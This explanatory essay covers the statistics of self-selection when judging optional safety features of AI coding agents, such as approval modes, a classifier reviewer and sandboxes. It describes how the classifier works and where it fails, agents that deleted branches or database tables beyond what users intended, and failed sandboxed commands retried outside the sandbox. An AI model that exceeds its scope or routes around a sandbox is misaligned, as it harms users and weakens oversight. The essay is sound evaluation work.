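# Self-selection into optional AI agent safety features: estimating their effect from usage data

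## Optional safety features in AI agents and the data they leave

An AI agent is a language model equipped with tools, so it can run code, edit files or send messages, whereas a chatbot only answers in text. Companies that sell agents build in safeguards, which are product features meant to prevent or limit harm from the agent's actions. Many of these are optional. A user can have the agent ask before it acts, have a second model do that check instead, confine the agent to one folder, or switch almost all the safeguards off. Anyone estimating how much harm such a feature prevents will probably start with usage records, since they already exist and cover many sessions. Comparing users who had the safeguard on with users who did not may mislead, because users choose their own settings. Those who choose a safeguard may differ from those who skip it, both in how they work and in what they ask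 the agent to do.

An agent acts through tool calls. The model writes a request, such as to run a command or fetch a page, the software around it carries out the request and returns the result, and the model picks its next step. Some calls are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, the example in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic had its model Claude grade 998,481 tool calls that customers' software had made through its public interface, and 0.8% of them appeared irreversible. Much of the damage worth preventing probably comes from this small fraction, so estimating harm means working with rare events.

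### One command, five ways to handle it

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a code project, and they can be stored on the programmer's own machine, on a shared server, or both. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected some by a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

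The deletion was a shell command, a text instruction to the operating system. How Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, handles such a command depends first on the approval mode, the setting that determines which actions need the user's approval, which get an automatic check, and which run without either.

Under manual approval, Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. It shows the deletion command and waits for the user's answer. This prevents the harm completely if the user notices that the command concerns the server and answers no, but not if the user approves it out of habit. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of these prompts, but most prompts are presumably for harmless commands, so we can't tell careful users from careless ones by this figure alone.

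The automatic check, which Claude Code calls auto mode, uses a second model to review actions instead of the user. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or force a prompt. Most file reading, and most editing inside the project folder, then goes ahead without review. Everything else, including the branch deletion, goes to the second model, a classifier that allows or blocks the action. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that a persuasive rationale cannot sway the decision, and removes the contents of files and web pages because an attacker could have planted instructions there. In the design that Anthropic first described, a quick pass leans towards blocking, and a slower pass with written reasoning re-examines whatever the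 quick one flagged. The classifier should block this deletion, because the request was vague and the action destructive. The agent then receives the refusal and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user.

In a sandbox, the operating system runs a command inside a boundary and blocks anything that crosses it, whether or not the user wanted it. According to Anthropic, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can by default write to the project folder and a temporary folder, and the first attempt to reach a new network address needs approval. Deleting branches on a server requires a network connection, so the sandbox would hold up the command at that point unless the user had already allowed the server's address. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may retry it outside, and the approval mode determines whether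 anyone reviews the retry.

Checkpoints are useful only after the agent has acted. Claude Code saves the state of the code before each user prompt, and the user can type `/rewind` to go back. But Anthropic limits this to changes that the agent made with its file-editing tools. Rewinding cannot undo what a shell command did to files or to a server, so a checkpoint would not help here, though it would have if the agent had damaged a source file with its editor.

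With checks bypassed, the deletion runs immediately. Claude Code still prompts the user in a few extreme cases, such as a command it recognises as wiping the user's home directory, but the user can turn that prompt off too. Anthropic tells users to reserve this mode for isolated environments, such as containers and virtual machines, where the agent cannot damage the host system.

### A safeguard compared with what?

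Auto mode tightens oversight for users who would otherwise bypass every check, but loosens it for those who would otherwise read each command before approving it. Anthropic tested auto mode's classifier on 52 dangerous actions that its agents had attempted in employees' real sessions, and the full two-pass check let 17% of them through. Anthropic judged this a substantial improvement on bypassing the checks but "arguably a regression" from careful manual approval. The percentage is rough because it comes from only 52 cases, but the ordering is plausible whatever the exact number. The effect of auto mode therefore has no definite sign until the alternative is specified, and that differs from user to user.

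The sandbox also adds one safeguard and removes another, though this is easier to miss. It puts a boundary around commands, but in Claude Code it comes with an "auto-allow" option that runs sandboxed commands without asking, even when the session is in Manual mode. A command that empties a source folder inside the project stays within the boundary, so it can run without warning, whereas manual approval would have shown it to the user first. When Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with a built-in agent, introduced its first sandbox, its *Agent Sandboxing* presented fewer interruptions as one of the benefits.

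### Who had to choose

An adopter is a user, or a session, with the safeguard switched on. The word suggests a decision, and often there was none.

In usage data, "sandbox on" is good evidence of a user's decision only where the sandbox is off by default. Claude Code's is off by default, so a user inside it has typed `/sandbox` or edited a settings file, unless an administrator turned it on for the whole organisation. The code editor Zed, from release 1.14, sandboxes its agent's terminal and web-fetching tools for all users by default, and the agent must ask before it writes outside the project or uses the network. Zed users in the sandbox may not know it exists, so the informative group is the users outside it, though some of them are outside only because their Windows shell does not support it. OpenAI's agent, Codex, also sandboxes local work by default.

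The safety options available to a user depend on the date as much as on the product. The changelog in Cursor's *Run Modes* records two changes made a week apart in 2026. On 22 May, Cursor withdrew "Ask Every Time" from new users, who can now get the same behaviour only by choosing an allowlist (a list of actions that run without approval) and leaving it empty. On 29 May, it shipped Auto-review as the recommended default. This mode runs allowlisted calls immediately, puts other shell commands in the sandbox when it can, and sends the rest to a classifier. Cursor's first sandbox, in version 2.0, was available only to macOS users on individual paid plans, so whether a Cursor user of that period had a sandbox reflected their computer and subscription as well as their caution.

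Claude Code's default approval mode also changed. It was Manual until August 2026, when sessions on several plans began to start in auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The current version starts interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan. Non-interactive runs still start in Manual, as do sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. Someone probably chose auto mode for a session in July 2026, but a session in November may be in auto mode only because nobody changed the setting.

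Claude Code creates checkpoints automatically, so there is no group of non-adopters to compare with. Users do choose whether to rewind to a checkpoint, and they rewind when they dislike what the agent has done. Sessions with a rewind would therefore look worse than sessions without one, even if every rewind repaired some damage.

Users sometimes change a setting without deciding to, so a switch in the log isn't always deliberate. In *Run mode not respected*, a bug report on Cursor's forum, a user describes approving one command and later finding that a pre-ticked checkbox in the approval prompt had moved the agent out of the allowlist mode they had selected. This is a single complaint, so we can't use it to estimate how often this happens.

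### What the records hold

Telemetry is the stream of usage records that a product sends to its maker. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, Claude Code reports operational metrics such as latency, reliability and usage patterns, without code or file paths. Companies that use Claude Code can also export a more detailed stream to their own servers, and Anthropic publishes the list of fields, which gives a fair idea of what such software can record:

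- For each permission decision, the export has the tool, the outcome (accept or reject) and where the decision came from, for instance a user's answer to a prompt.
- A change of approval mode produces an event with the old mode, the new mode and usually the trigger. A keystroke by the user is better evidence of a choice than a change that the software made by itself.
- When a tool finishes, the export gives its duration and whether it succeeded.
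- Separate counters track sessions, commits (saved sets of code changes) and active time, with the user's typing and reading apart from the agent's work.

In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic also counted how often users interrupted Claude mid-task and compared this with how long they had used the product. Other developers collect comparable data. Cline, another coding agent, can emit events about tasks, tool use and workspaces, and Zed records which features and tools people use, the file types they open and the size of their projects.

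Some of these fields record less than their names suggest. When Claude Code approves a call without prompting, the export gives the source as "config", whether the approval came from the active approval mode, a saved rule, a permission granted earlier in the session or the tool being inherently harmless. An analyst therefore cannot tell from that field alone whether the classifier examined a call or the call ran under bypass. The mode event appears only when the mode changes, so a session that stays in one mode has no such event. Commands can also run without a sandbox while the sandbox setting is on, because Claude Code by default continues without it if it fails to start.

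A larger gap is that none of the fields above measures harm. If the agent deletes the wrong folder and the command finishes without an error, the record shows a success. By default, Claude Code also leaves out the text of prompts and the details of commands, so the analyst may see only that a shell command ran, how long it took, and who approved it. The export has no field for whether the folder was a scratch copy or three weeks of unsaved work, or whether a backup existed.

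Protections outside the product are just as hard to see. Anthropic recommends that users who want Claude to work unattended with approval prompts off run it in a container or virtual machine. Users who follow this advice appear in the approval-mode data as having no safeguard, though they may be among the best protected. Anthropic acknowledges in its autonomy study that there may be safeguards it cannot observe, and that it often cannot tell whether an action was real or part of a simulation.

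Telemetry also does not record a user's attitude to risk. Frequent interruptions or rejections of commands may hint at it, but both have other explanations. Some users are missing from the data altogether, because anyone can opt out of Claude Code's telemetry and it is off by default for customers who use the model through cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock. Many of those customers are presumably businesses.

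### The problem of self-selection

Suppose a town finds fewer head injuries among cyclists who wear helmets. The riders self-selected, meaning they chose whether to wear one, so the two groups differed even before helmets had any effect. Cautious people may be more likely to buy helmets, and they also brake earlier. Caution is then a confounder, a factor that affects both whether the safeguard is on and how much harm occurs, and it makes helmets look more protective than they are. Busy roads can be a confounder in the opposite direction, if people who ride in heavy traffic buy helmets for that reason and still have more collisions.

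A rider may also go down a hill faster because of the helmet. Taking more risk because one feels protected is called risk compensation. It differs from confounding because the helmet itself causes the rider to speed up.

A developer whose agent has access to a live customer database may switch on the agent's sandbox because a mistake would do serious damage, while a hobbyist with nothing at stake never looks for the setting. Another developer switches it on, feels safe, and starts leaving the agent running overnight. Someone who had always run the agent overnight and added the sandbox later would produce much the same records, showing the sandbox on, long sessions and few interruptions. A higher or lower rate of harm among adopters therefore doesn't show by itself whether the sandbox reduces harm or different people use it.

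## Deciding which effect to measure, and why the simple comparison misses it

Statisticians call the quantity a study sets out to estimate its estimand. In *What is Your Estimand?*, Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart want researchers to define it precisely, in terms that do not depend on any statistical model. "The effect of the sandbox on harm" is too vague because it could mean the harm the sandbox prevents among its present users or the harm it would prevent if everyone used it, and the two can differ greatly.

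An international guideline for drug trials, ICH E9(R1), provides a checklist for defining the effect to measure. *The Estimand Framework and Causal Inference* (2024) lists its five parts: the population, the treatments, the endpoint (the outcome of interest), the summary measure, and the handling of intercurrent events. Intercurrent events happen after treatment starts and complicate the outcome, such as a patient giving up the drug. In *Estimands in Real-World Evidence Studies* (2023), a working group of the American Statistical Association warns that defining the effect takes more care when the data come from ordinary practice, because the population is more mixed and the treatments are messier. Agent telemetry is this kind of data, and users can switch modes mid-session.

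### Compared with which mode, and for whom

Both sides of the comparison need a description because each can combine several settings. In Claude Code, "sandbox on" covers at least two treatments, with and without auto-allow, and "sandbox off" covers every approval mode. The alternative to auto mode is just as mixed. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with checks bypassed. An analyst who compares auto mode with all other sessions pools these with manually approved ones. If more users started bypassing checks, the difference could change sign from one month to the next even though auto mode had not changed.

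A user choosing between two modes needs a comparison of those two modes, but a company deciding whether to change a default needs to compare the new default with the mix of modes that the affected users would otherwise have run.

The decision should also determine which users to average over. For reporting what users have gained from a feature, a tutorial on opt-in AI features by freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming, recommends the effect on adopters, which is the average change the feature causes among those who chose it. Extending the feature to users who have not opted in changes nothing for adopters, so that decision depends on the effect on non-adopters. The tutorial's recommendation for this decision, the average effect over all users, is slightly off because it compares everyone having the feature with nobody having it. An experiment that randomly invites users to switch the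 feature on measures yet another average, the effect on users who switch it on because of the invitation.

Users may take more risks when the sandbox is on (risk compensation), so the analyst must also decide whether to count that change as part of the sandbox's effect. A company deciding whether to ship the sandbox should count any resulting harm, because it will occur if the company ships. An engineer who wants to know how well the sandbox stops dangerous commands should hold the user's behaviour fixed. Harm records contain only the net result, so separating the effect of blocking from the effect of changed behaviour requires further evidence.

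### Two outcomes for every user

Under the standard definition, a safeguard's causal effect on a user is the difference between two potential outcomes: the harm the user would suffer in a month with the safeguard, and the harm they would suffer in the same month without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes, because the user spends the month either with the safeguard or without it, so an analyst has to work with averages over groups.

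*The Experimental Ideal*, a draft textbook chapter by the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, shows how misleading a simple comparison of averages can be. In a 2005 US health survey, people rated their own health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). The 7,774 who had spent a night in hospital during the past year averaged 2.79, and the 90,049 who had not averaged 2.07. The gap probably arises because ill people go to hospital, and many of them are still less healthy than average when they leave, even if the treatment helped them. Reading the gap as the effect of hospital treatment would mean concluding that hospitals make people ill.

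The same reasoning applies to a safeguard. Write $Y_1$ for a user's harm with the safeguard and $Y_0$ for their harm without it, and let $A$ be 1 for adopters and 0 for non-adopters. $E$ stands for an average, and the bar means "among". Telemetry, if it recorded harm, would give $Y_1$ for adopters and $Y_0$ for non-adopters, so the observed gap is

$$E[Y_1 \mid A=1] - E[Y_0 \mid A=0].$$

Now subtract and add $E[Y_0 \mid A=1]$, the harm that adopters would have suffered without the safeguard. The total stays the same, and the terms fall into two pairs:

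$$\underbrace{E[Y_1 \mid A=1] - E[Y_0 \mid A=1]}_{\text{effect on adopters}} + \underbrace{E[Y_0 \mid A=1] - E[Y_0 \mid A=0]}_{\text{selection bias}}$$

Selection bias is the difference in harm there would be between adopters and non-adopters if nobody had the safeguard. The formula is only arithmetic, so it holds for any product and any pattern of choices. But the effect on adopters and the selection bias both depend on $E[Y_0 \mid A=1]$, the average harm adopters would have had without the safeguard, which no log can record. An analyst with only the observed gap could therefore defend any effect on adopters by assuming a suitable bias.

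The notation assumes that a user's harm depends only on that user's own setting. This assumption can fail when users work in teams. If a sandbox stops one developer's agent from deleting branches on a shared server, it also benefits the colleagues who own those branches, who may not have turned on the sandbox themselves.

### An invented example

All the figures in this example are invented. A company sells a coding agent with an optional sandbox, which is off by default. The outcome is the number of users per 1,000 who have at least one harmful event in a month. The sandbox's effect is measured against what would happen to the same users with it off, in whatever approval mode they would then choose. Users' reactions to the sandbox, such as switching approval modes, therefore count as part of its effect.

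Users differ in how they would respond to an invitation to switch the sandbox on. Always-takers have it on whether or not they are invited, compliers switch it on only if invited, and never-takers leave it off even if invited.

| Group (invented figures) | Share of users | Harm without sandbox | Harm with sandbox | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-takers | 20% | 12 | 6 | −6 |
| Compliers | 30% | 5 | 3 | −2 |
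| Never-takers | 50% | 4 | 3 | −1 |

The sandbox helps every group. Always-takers gain most, perhaps because these developers give the agent access to live databases, where its mistakes can do the most damage.

The sandbox halves the rate of harmful events among adopters, from 12 to 6 per 1,000 users. The company has not yet invited anybody, so the adopters are the always-takers, and the non-adopters are the compliers and never-takers together. The non-adopters' rate is (0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 4) ÷ 0.8 = 4.375 per 1,000. The observed gap is 6 − 4.375 = 1.625, so the sandbox appears to add about 1.6 harmed users per 1,000. Without the sandbox, the adopters' rate would have exceeded the non-adopters' by 12 − 4.375 = 7.625, which is the selection bias. Adding this bias to the true effect of −6 gives the observed gap of 1.625.

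The average effect over all users is 0.2 × (−6) + 0.3 × (−2) + 0.5 × (−1) = −2.3. If the company used this average to decide whether to switch the sandbox on for everyone who lacks it, it would expect to prevent 2.3 cases per 1,000 of those users. But the effect on these non-adopters is only (0.3 × (−2) + 0.5 × (−1)) ÷ 0.8 = −1.375. The average overstates the gain by two thirds because it includes the large benefit to always-takers, who already have the sandbox.

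### When cautious users opt in

Selection can also make a safeguard look more effective than it is. In a variant of the invented example, the non-adopters are the same, but the adopters are cautious people who give the agent small tasks and read what it proposes. Of every 1,000 such adopters, 2 would have a harmful event without the sandbox and 1.5 with it. The non-adopters' rate is still 4.375 per 1,000, so the observed gap is 1.5 − 4.375 = −2.875, while the effect on adopters is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. The bias is 2 − 4.375 = −2.375, and the simple comparison makes the sandbox look almost six times as protective as it is.

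Insurance is a real case of cautious people opting in. Economists long expected people who buy more insurance to be worse risks, like the always-takers in the invented example. In *Private Information and its Effect on Market Equilibrium*, Finkelstein and McGarry found that more cautious people were more likely to hold long-term care insurance and less likely to enter a nursing home. Some buyers did have private reasons to expect that they would need care. The two kinds of buyer roughly offset each other, so people with insurance did not enter nursing homes more often overall. Even a gap near zero can therefore hide strong selection in both directions.

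Antivirus software is closer to the present problem, because the evidence was telemetry on an optional safeguard. In April 2013, Microsoft announced the raw ratio in the headline of a press release, *Malware Infections 5.5 Times More Likely Without Antivirus Software* (2013). Alyias, Henry and colleagues (2013) presented the underlying analysis in *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report Volume 14*, using records from a malware-removal tool to compare computers with and without up-to-date protection. They concluded that installing protection could cut infections by more than 80%. A ratio of 5.5 implies a cut of 82% only if the unprotected computers would have been just as safe as the others had they run the software.

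The report gives reasons to doubt that. Some people switched protection off to run programs it would have removed. Some malware disables protection, so on those computers the infection caused the lack of protection. On Windows 8, which had protection on by default, unprotected computers had 16.2 times the infection rate of protected ones. Alyias and colleagues took this as a sign that protection did far more good on Windows 8 than elsewhere. But only 7 to 8% of Windows 8 computers were unprotected, compared with about 24% of all computers, and the report acknowledges that many of those Windows 8 users had probably disabled protection on purpose. The threat that Microsoft's products detected most often on Windows 8 was a family of tools for generating licence keys for pirated software. A default that leaves only such users unprotected would raise the ratio even if the antivirus software worked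 no better on Windows 8. Antivirus software very probably prevented infections, but this comparison cannot show how many.

For an agent's sandbox, the bias could plausibly run in either direction, and both biases may be present among users of the same product. An analyst therefore needs evidence on who opts in before calling the observed gap a conservative estimate or an upper limit.

### Why more data does not help

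An estimate can be wrong because of chance or because of bias, and more data reduces only the chance error. The usual measure of total error, the mean squared error, is the variance plus the square of the bias, so in a very large dataset nearly all of the error comes from bias.

In the invented example where the adopters are always-takers, suppose the company has records for 10,000 users. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −2.1 to 5.3, and a sensible analyst would conclude little. With a million users, the interval is 1.3 to 2.0. The analyst can now rule out chance and may confidently conclude that the sandbox increases harm. But the true effect on adopters, −6, lies outside both intervals, about 4 standard errors from the estimate in the smaller dataset and about 41 in the larger one.

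Survey statisticians call this the big data paradox. In *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, Meng (2018) summarized it as "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." He studied polls from the 2016 US presidential election and calculated that slight self-selection among respondents had made a huge sample worth no more than a simple random sample of about 400 people, a 99.98% loss in effective sample size. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) found the same pattern in 2024, with larger errors in predicting Donald Trump's vote share in states where the poll had more respondents. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) found that two very large surveys overestimated uptake by double digits during the Covid-19 pandemic. It recommends spending on a sample's quality before its size, and cites a poll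 of about 1,000 people per wave that selected its respondents more carefully.

People in those surveys chose whether to be in the data, whereas here users choose whether to use the safeguard. A company can therefore have telemetry from nearly all its users and still have selection bias. Data on every user would remove sampling error, but the selection bias would still be 7.625.

Biased data can still be useful for tracking change. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) argues that a large self-selected survey which gets the level of vaccination wrong may still show relative patterns, such as the trend. Similarly, a company could compare the gap between adopters and non-adopters before and after it improves its sandbox. If the bias stays constant, it cancels out of the change in the gap. But the bias will shift if the improvement attracts new kinds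 of adopters or the company changes a default in the same month.

### Harm per user, per session or per action

The invented example counts harmed users. An analyst could also measure harm per session or per agent action, and heavy users may well be more interested in safety features. Suppose adopters run 25 sessions a month with 60 actions each, non-adopters run 20 sessions with 40 actions each, and every harmed user has exactly one harmful event.

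| Unit (invented figures) | Adopters | Non-adopters | Adopters look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per 1,000 users | 6 | 4.375 | worse |
| Per 1,000 sessions | 0.24 | 0.22 | slightly worse |
| Per million actions | 4.0 | 5.5 | better |

The harmful events are the same in every row. Dividing by actions happens to give the right sign but does not remove the selection bias. If the sandbox doesn't change the amount of activity, adopters would have had 8 harmful events per million actions without it, so the sandbox's effect on them is −4, but the observed gap is only −1.5.

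Even with random assignment, analysts still have to choose between pooling all events and averaging each user's rate, and the two methods can give opposite results. *Dealing With Ratio Metrics in A/B Testing* (Nie, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) reports that this sometimes happened in experiments at the online marketplace eBay. The paper gives an example with two segments, each with one control user and one treated user. In the first segment, the control user scores 200 out of 300 and the treated user 20 out of 24, so the rate rises from 67% to 83%. In the second, the scores are 10 out of 30 and 100 out of 200, so the rate rises from 33% to 50%. The average of the users' rates goes up by 17 points, but the pooled rate falls by 10 points because pooling gives heavy users more weight and most of the treated events come from the segment with the lower rate. Nie and colleagues advise analysing each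 segment separately when the two methods contradict each other.

A safeguard can also change the denominator. *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) describes a bad product change that drives away less active users and so raises revenue per remaining user. A sandbox could have a similar effect by increasing trivial work. If it prevented no harm, but its users liked seeing fewer prompts and handed over twice as many harmless actions, harm per action would halve while harm per user stayed the same. The denominator in Anthropic's August 2026 comparison of auto mode with manual approval needs a similar check, since it consists of sessions that the company's own safety system had flagged.

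The available data may restrict which effect can be measured. For its autonomy study, Anthropic could analyse customers' agents on its public interface only one tool call at a time, so it could not see how actions combined into longer sequences. Some harm arises only from the sequence. Reading a password file and posting to a public website may each be routine, but an agent that does one and then the other may have leaked the password. In Claude Code, Anthropic could follow whole sessions, but session data also have gaps. A later Anthropic study of Claude Code covered about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people over seven months, an average of 1.7 sessions each. Anthropic puts average use at 20 hours a week, so the study presumably covered a small part of most people's work. Data like these could support an estimate of the rate of harm per session, but not of the share of users harmed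 in a month.

Harm per user per month is usually the safest measure for deciding who should have the sandbox. It counts everyone who had the agent at the start of the month, including those who then used it less, and extra harmless activity does not lower it. However, it counts the loss of a scratch file the same as the loss of a production database unless the definition of a harmful event sets a minimum severity. Harm per session suits a decision about whether to start one more session of a particular kind. That analysis also has to record whether the sandbox was on in each session, because a user who turns it on only for risky jobs is an adopter in some sessions and a non-adopter in others. The selection then happens between one person's tasks.

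## Finding out who turns the features on

Surveys and usage studies now show fairly well which users prefer which approval mode, but hardly any of them measured damage, so whether a trait raises or lowers the harm rate is mostly inference. Much of the evidence also concerns users who loosen approval, in which case the safeguard's adopters are the users who keep the stricter mode.

### Risk appetite

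People who dislike risk presumably turn on more safeguards, which would make a safeguard look more effective than it is, as with the cautious adopters in the variant of the invented example.

In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) found that developers who tolerate more risk are willing to give an AI more autonomy. They asked 448 Microsoft developers where they did and did not want AI in their work, and graded 1,535 answers by the highest level of autonomy each one allowed. A developer one standard deviation more tolerant of risk had about 41% higher odds of letting the AI go ahead without required approval. But everything the researchers measured, including the type of task, explained only 7% of the variation in the answers. Adding a separate baseline for each developer raised this to 49%, so developers differed in consistent ways that the measured traits did not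 capture. An analyst who adds a short risk questionnaire to the telemetry would probably miss most of these differences. The answers also describe what developers wanted over the next one to three years, which may not match the settings they use.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 users of coding agents about their current practices. Of these, 62% were very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands. But when the researchers tested 80 pairings of a concern with a safeguard, they found none in which more worried developers used the safeguard significantly more. With a sample this size and a correction for testing many pairs, the study could have missed a modest association. Still, worry may have less to do with the choice of safeguards than the example of the cautious cyclist suggests.

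Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 22.4% refuse to give blanket permission and want the agent to ask each time, while 20.6% approve requests by default. These choices may reflect the task more than a person's general caution, for example when someone refuses blanket permission because the project holds customer data.

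### Expertise

Expertise could raise or lower the harm rate. An expert may spot a bad command sooner, but may also let the agent do much more before checking its work. Expertise may be in using the agent, in software generally or in the task at hand, and the distinction matters because telemetry measures only the first with any accuracy.

The main evidence on experience with the agent is Anthropic's autonomy study. Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions gave the agent full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more, in around 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent between user messages), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. If so, the users who use full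 automatic approval are the ones best able to catch a mistake, and a comparison of modes would make it look safer than it would be for a beginner.

The rise from 20% to 40% could have happened without individual users changing their minds about risk. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, and Anthropic notes that some users may have been configuring the product to match their preference for independence as they got to know it. Those users would have wanted automatic approval from the start but taken a few weeks to set it up.

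Users who reach 750 sessions are also very heavy users. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These users may have approved everything automatically from their first week. Distinguishing a change in users' behaviour from a change in which users remain would require following the same accounts from their first session. The higher interruption rate is also ambiguous. Anthropic notes that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks that need more human input.

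Years of software experience are a poor substitute for data on a user's experience with AI tools. Choudhuri and colleagues found that people with more AI tool experience tended to accept more autonomy, but found no clear relation for software engineering experience. A company that knows its customers' job titles therefore can't assume that senior engineers choose modes that give the agent more autonomy.

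A person's expertise can vary from task to task within a week. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives the example of a senior engineer who is a beginner at Rust. Claude rated the user's expertise at the task from each session's transcript. A novice's prompt typically set off about five actions by the agent, and an expert's about twelve. The study did not report approval modes, but more actions per prompt mean more permission requests under manual approval, so experts have a stronger reason to turn it off. More actions also mean more chances for something to go wrong.

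Part of that gap comes from the work itself. After controlling for the kind of work, its estimated value, the user's occupation and a few other things, Anthropic found 9% more actions for each step up a five-point scale of expertise. Over the four steps from novice to expert, this compounds to about 41%, compared with 140% in the raw figures. If an analyst finds more harm among experts, the reason may therefore be largely the tasks that experts bring.

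### Task type

If users save a safeguard for dangerous work, adopters will have more harm than others even when the safeguard works well, as the always-takers do in the invented example. Both official and unofficial advice encourages this. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists manual approval as suited to learning, sensitive repositories and unfamiliar tasks. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it still recommended that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. Users who follow this advice run their riskiest sessions in the strictest mode.

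Many practitioners say their caution depends on the situation. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than other requests, and 30.8% said they are more careful at work than on personal projects. 82.2% said they grant permission more readily when the agent runs in a controlled or isolated environment. An analyst comparing sandboxed with unsandboxed sessions should therefore expect approval habits to differ too.

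Other evidence suggests the opposite, that people oversee agents less where more can go wrong. On its public interface, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both percentages are upper bounds because Claude, which classified the calls, sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. Complex tasks are not necessarily dangerous, since an agent writing a compiler in an empty folder can do little damage. But Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in the survey among the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems. For six of the seven types of action, they approved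 actions without close review more often than other developers did.

Developers may also use a loose setting where the stakes are high because nobody considered the two together. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on one team who had turned off approval of individual commands because the prompts slowed them down. Their development environments also held credentials for production databases, and two of the agents later issued commands to delete tables there. Both were temporary tables that the developer had just created, so nothing of value was lost. This anecdote doesn't show how common such cases are, but it does show why an analyst needs to know what an agent could reach. A record of the approval mode alone would not distinguish these sessions from a hobbyist's.

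Users may also choose which tasks to start according to the tools they will have. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found this in an experiment on whether AI speeds up programmers. Developers submitted tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Between 30% and 50% of the developers surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and some developers declined to take part. METR concluded that it was missing the tasks where AI helps most, so its estimate of the speed-up was probably too low. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

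A sandbox could also change which tasks users give the agent. If it makes deploying software awkward, users may do that step by hand. Their logged sessions will then contain few deployments, and their work would look safe only because the sandbox is inconvenient. The mix of tasks after adoption is therefore a bad guide to the kind of user who adopted.

### What the surveys cannot settle

Self-reports are useful for deciding which differences to look for, but much less useful for judging their size. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, yet only 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully. Of the respondents surveyed by Wu and colleagues, 63% require approval or warnings before risky actions, and 64% often approve at least one type of action without close review. So even when users truthfully report that approval is on, we can't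 tell from their answer how much protection it provides.

The respondents to both surveys were volunteers, who may hold stronger opinions about agents than the average user. Salerno and colleagues asked few background questions, so they could not compare answers by tool or seniority. Practitioners who grant permission more readily in isolated environments may seldom work in them. Neither survey links respondents' answers to their actual settings or to harm, so neither can show the sign of the selection bias for a particular product.

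### Heavy use and recent bad experiences

Someone who runs the agent five times as often has roughly five times as many chances of a harmful event, other things being equal. Heavy users are probably more likely to discover an optional sandbox, which would raise the harm per user among its adopters and make the sandbox look less effective. They also loosen approval more, judging by Anthropic's figures at 750 sessions, which would have the opposite effect on the estimate for manual approval and make it look more effective.

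Public datasets also select for enthusiastic users. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had opted in to a logging tool, a population it describes as early adopters. The data still help show what a count of interruptions leaves out. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in another 45.7%, mostly by correcting it or reporting a failure, so interruptions made up about a tenth of these responses. Because Claude Code's export omits the text of prompts by default, an analyst who used interruptions to measure watchfulness would miss most of the other signs.

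A recent bad experience differs from the other traits because its influence may fade. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 207 incidents and exploits in which agents overwrote, deleted or leaked files. Where the reports gave the information, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, and 40% of cases involved a loss that nobody could fully recover. People rarely report damage they haven't noticed, so the 83% figure is probably too high for incidents in general. But a user who has just lost a week's work has an obvious reason to look for a sandbox or a stricter mode.

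There is little evidence on how many do so. One of the people Salerno and colleagues interviewed had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents, but Wu and colleagues' survey found the opposite pattern. Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might have explained it because frequent users hear more stories and face more prompts. The survey was done at a single point in time, so developers may have been approving actions this way before they learned of any incident or worrying practice, and knowing about an incident is a much milder experience than losing one's own files.

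### Comparing users before they adopt

A company can check its own users more directly by looking at future adopters while they still have the safeguard off. For example, it can take everyone who had the sandbox off throughout May, divide them by whether they switched it on in June, and compare their records from May. Nobody in either group had the sandbox on that month, so it cannot have caused any difference between them. Using the same month for both groups also prevents a new model or a product update from affecting only one of them.

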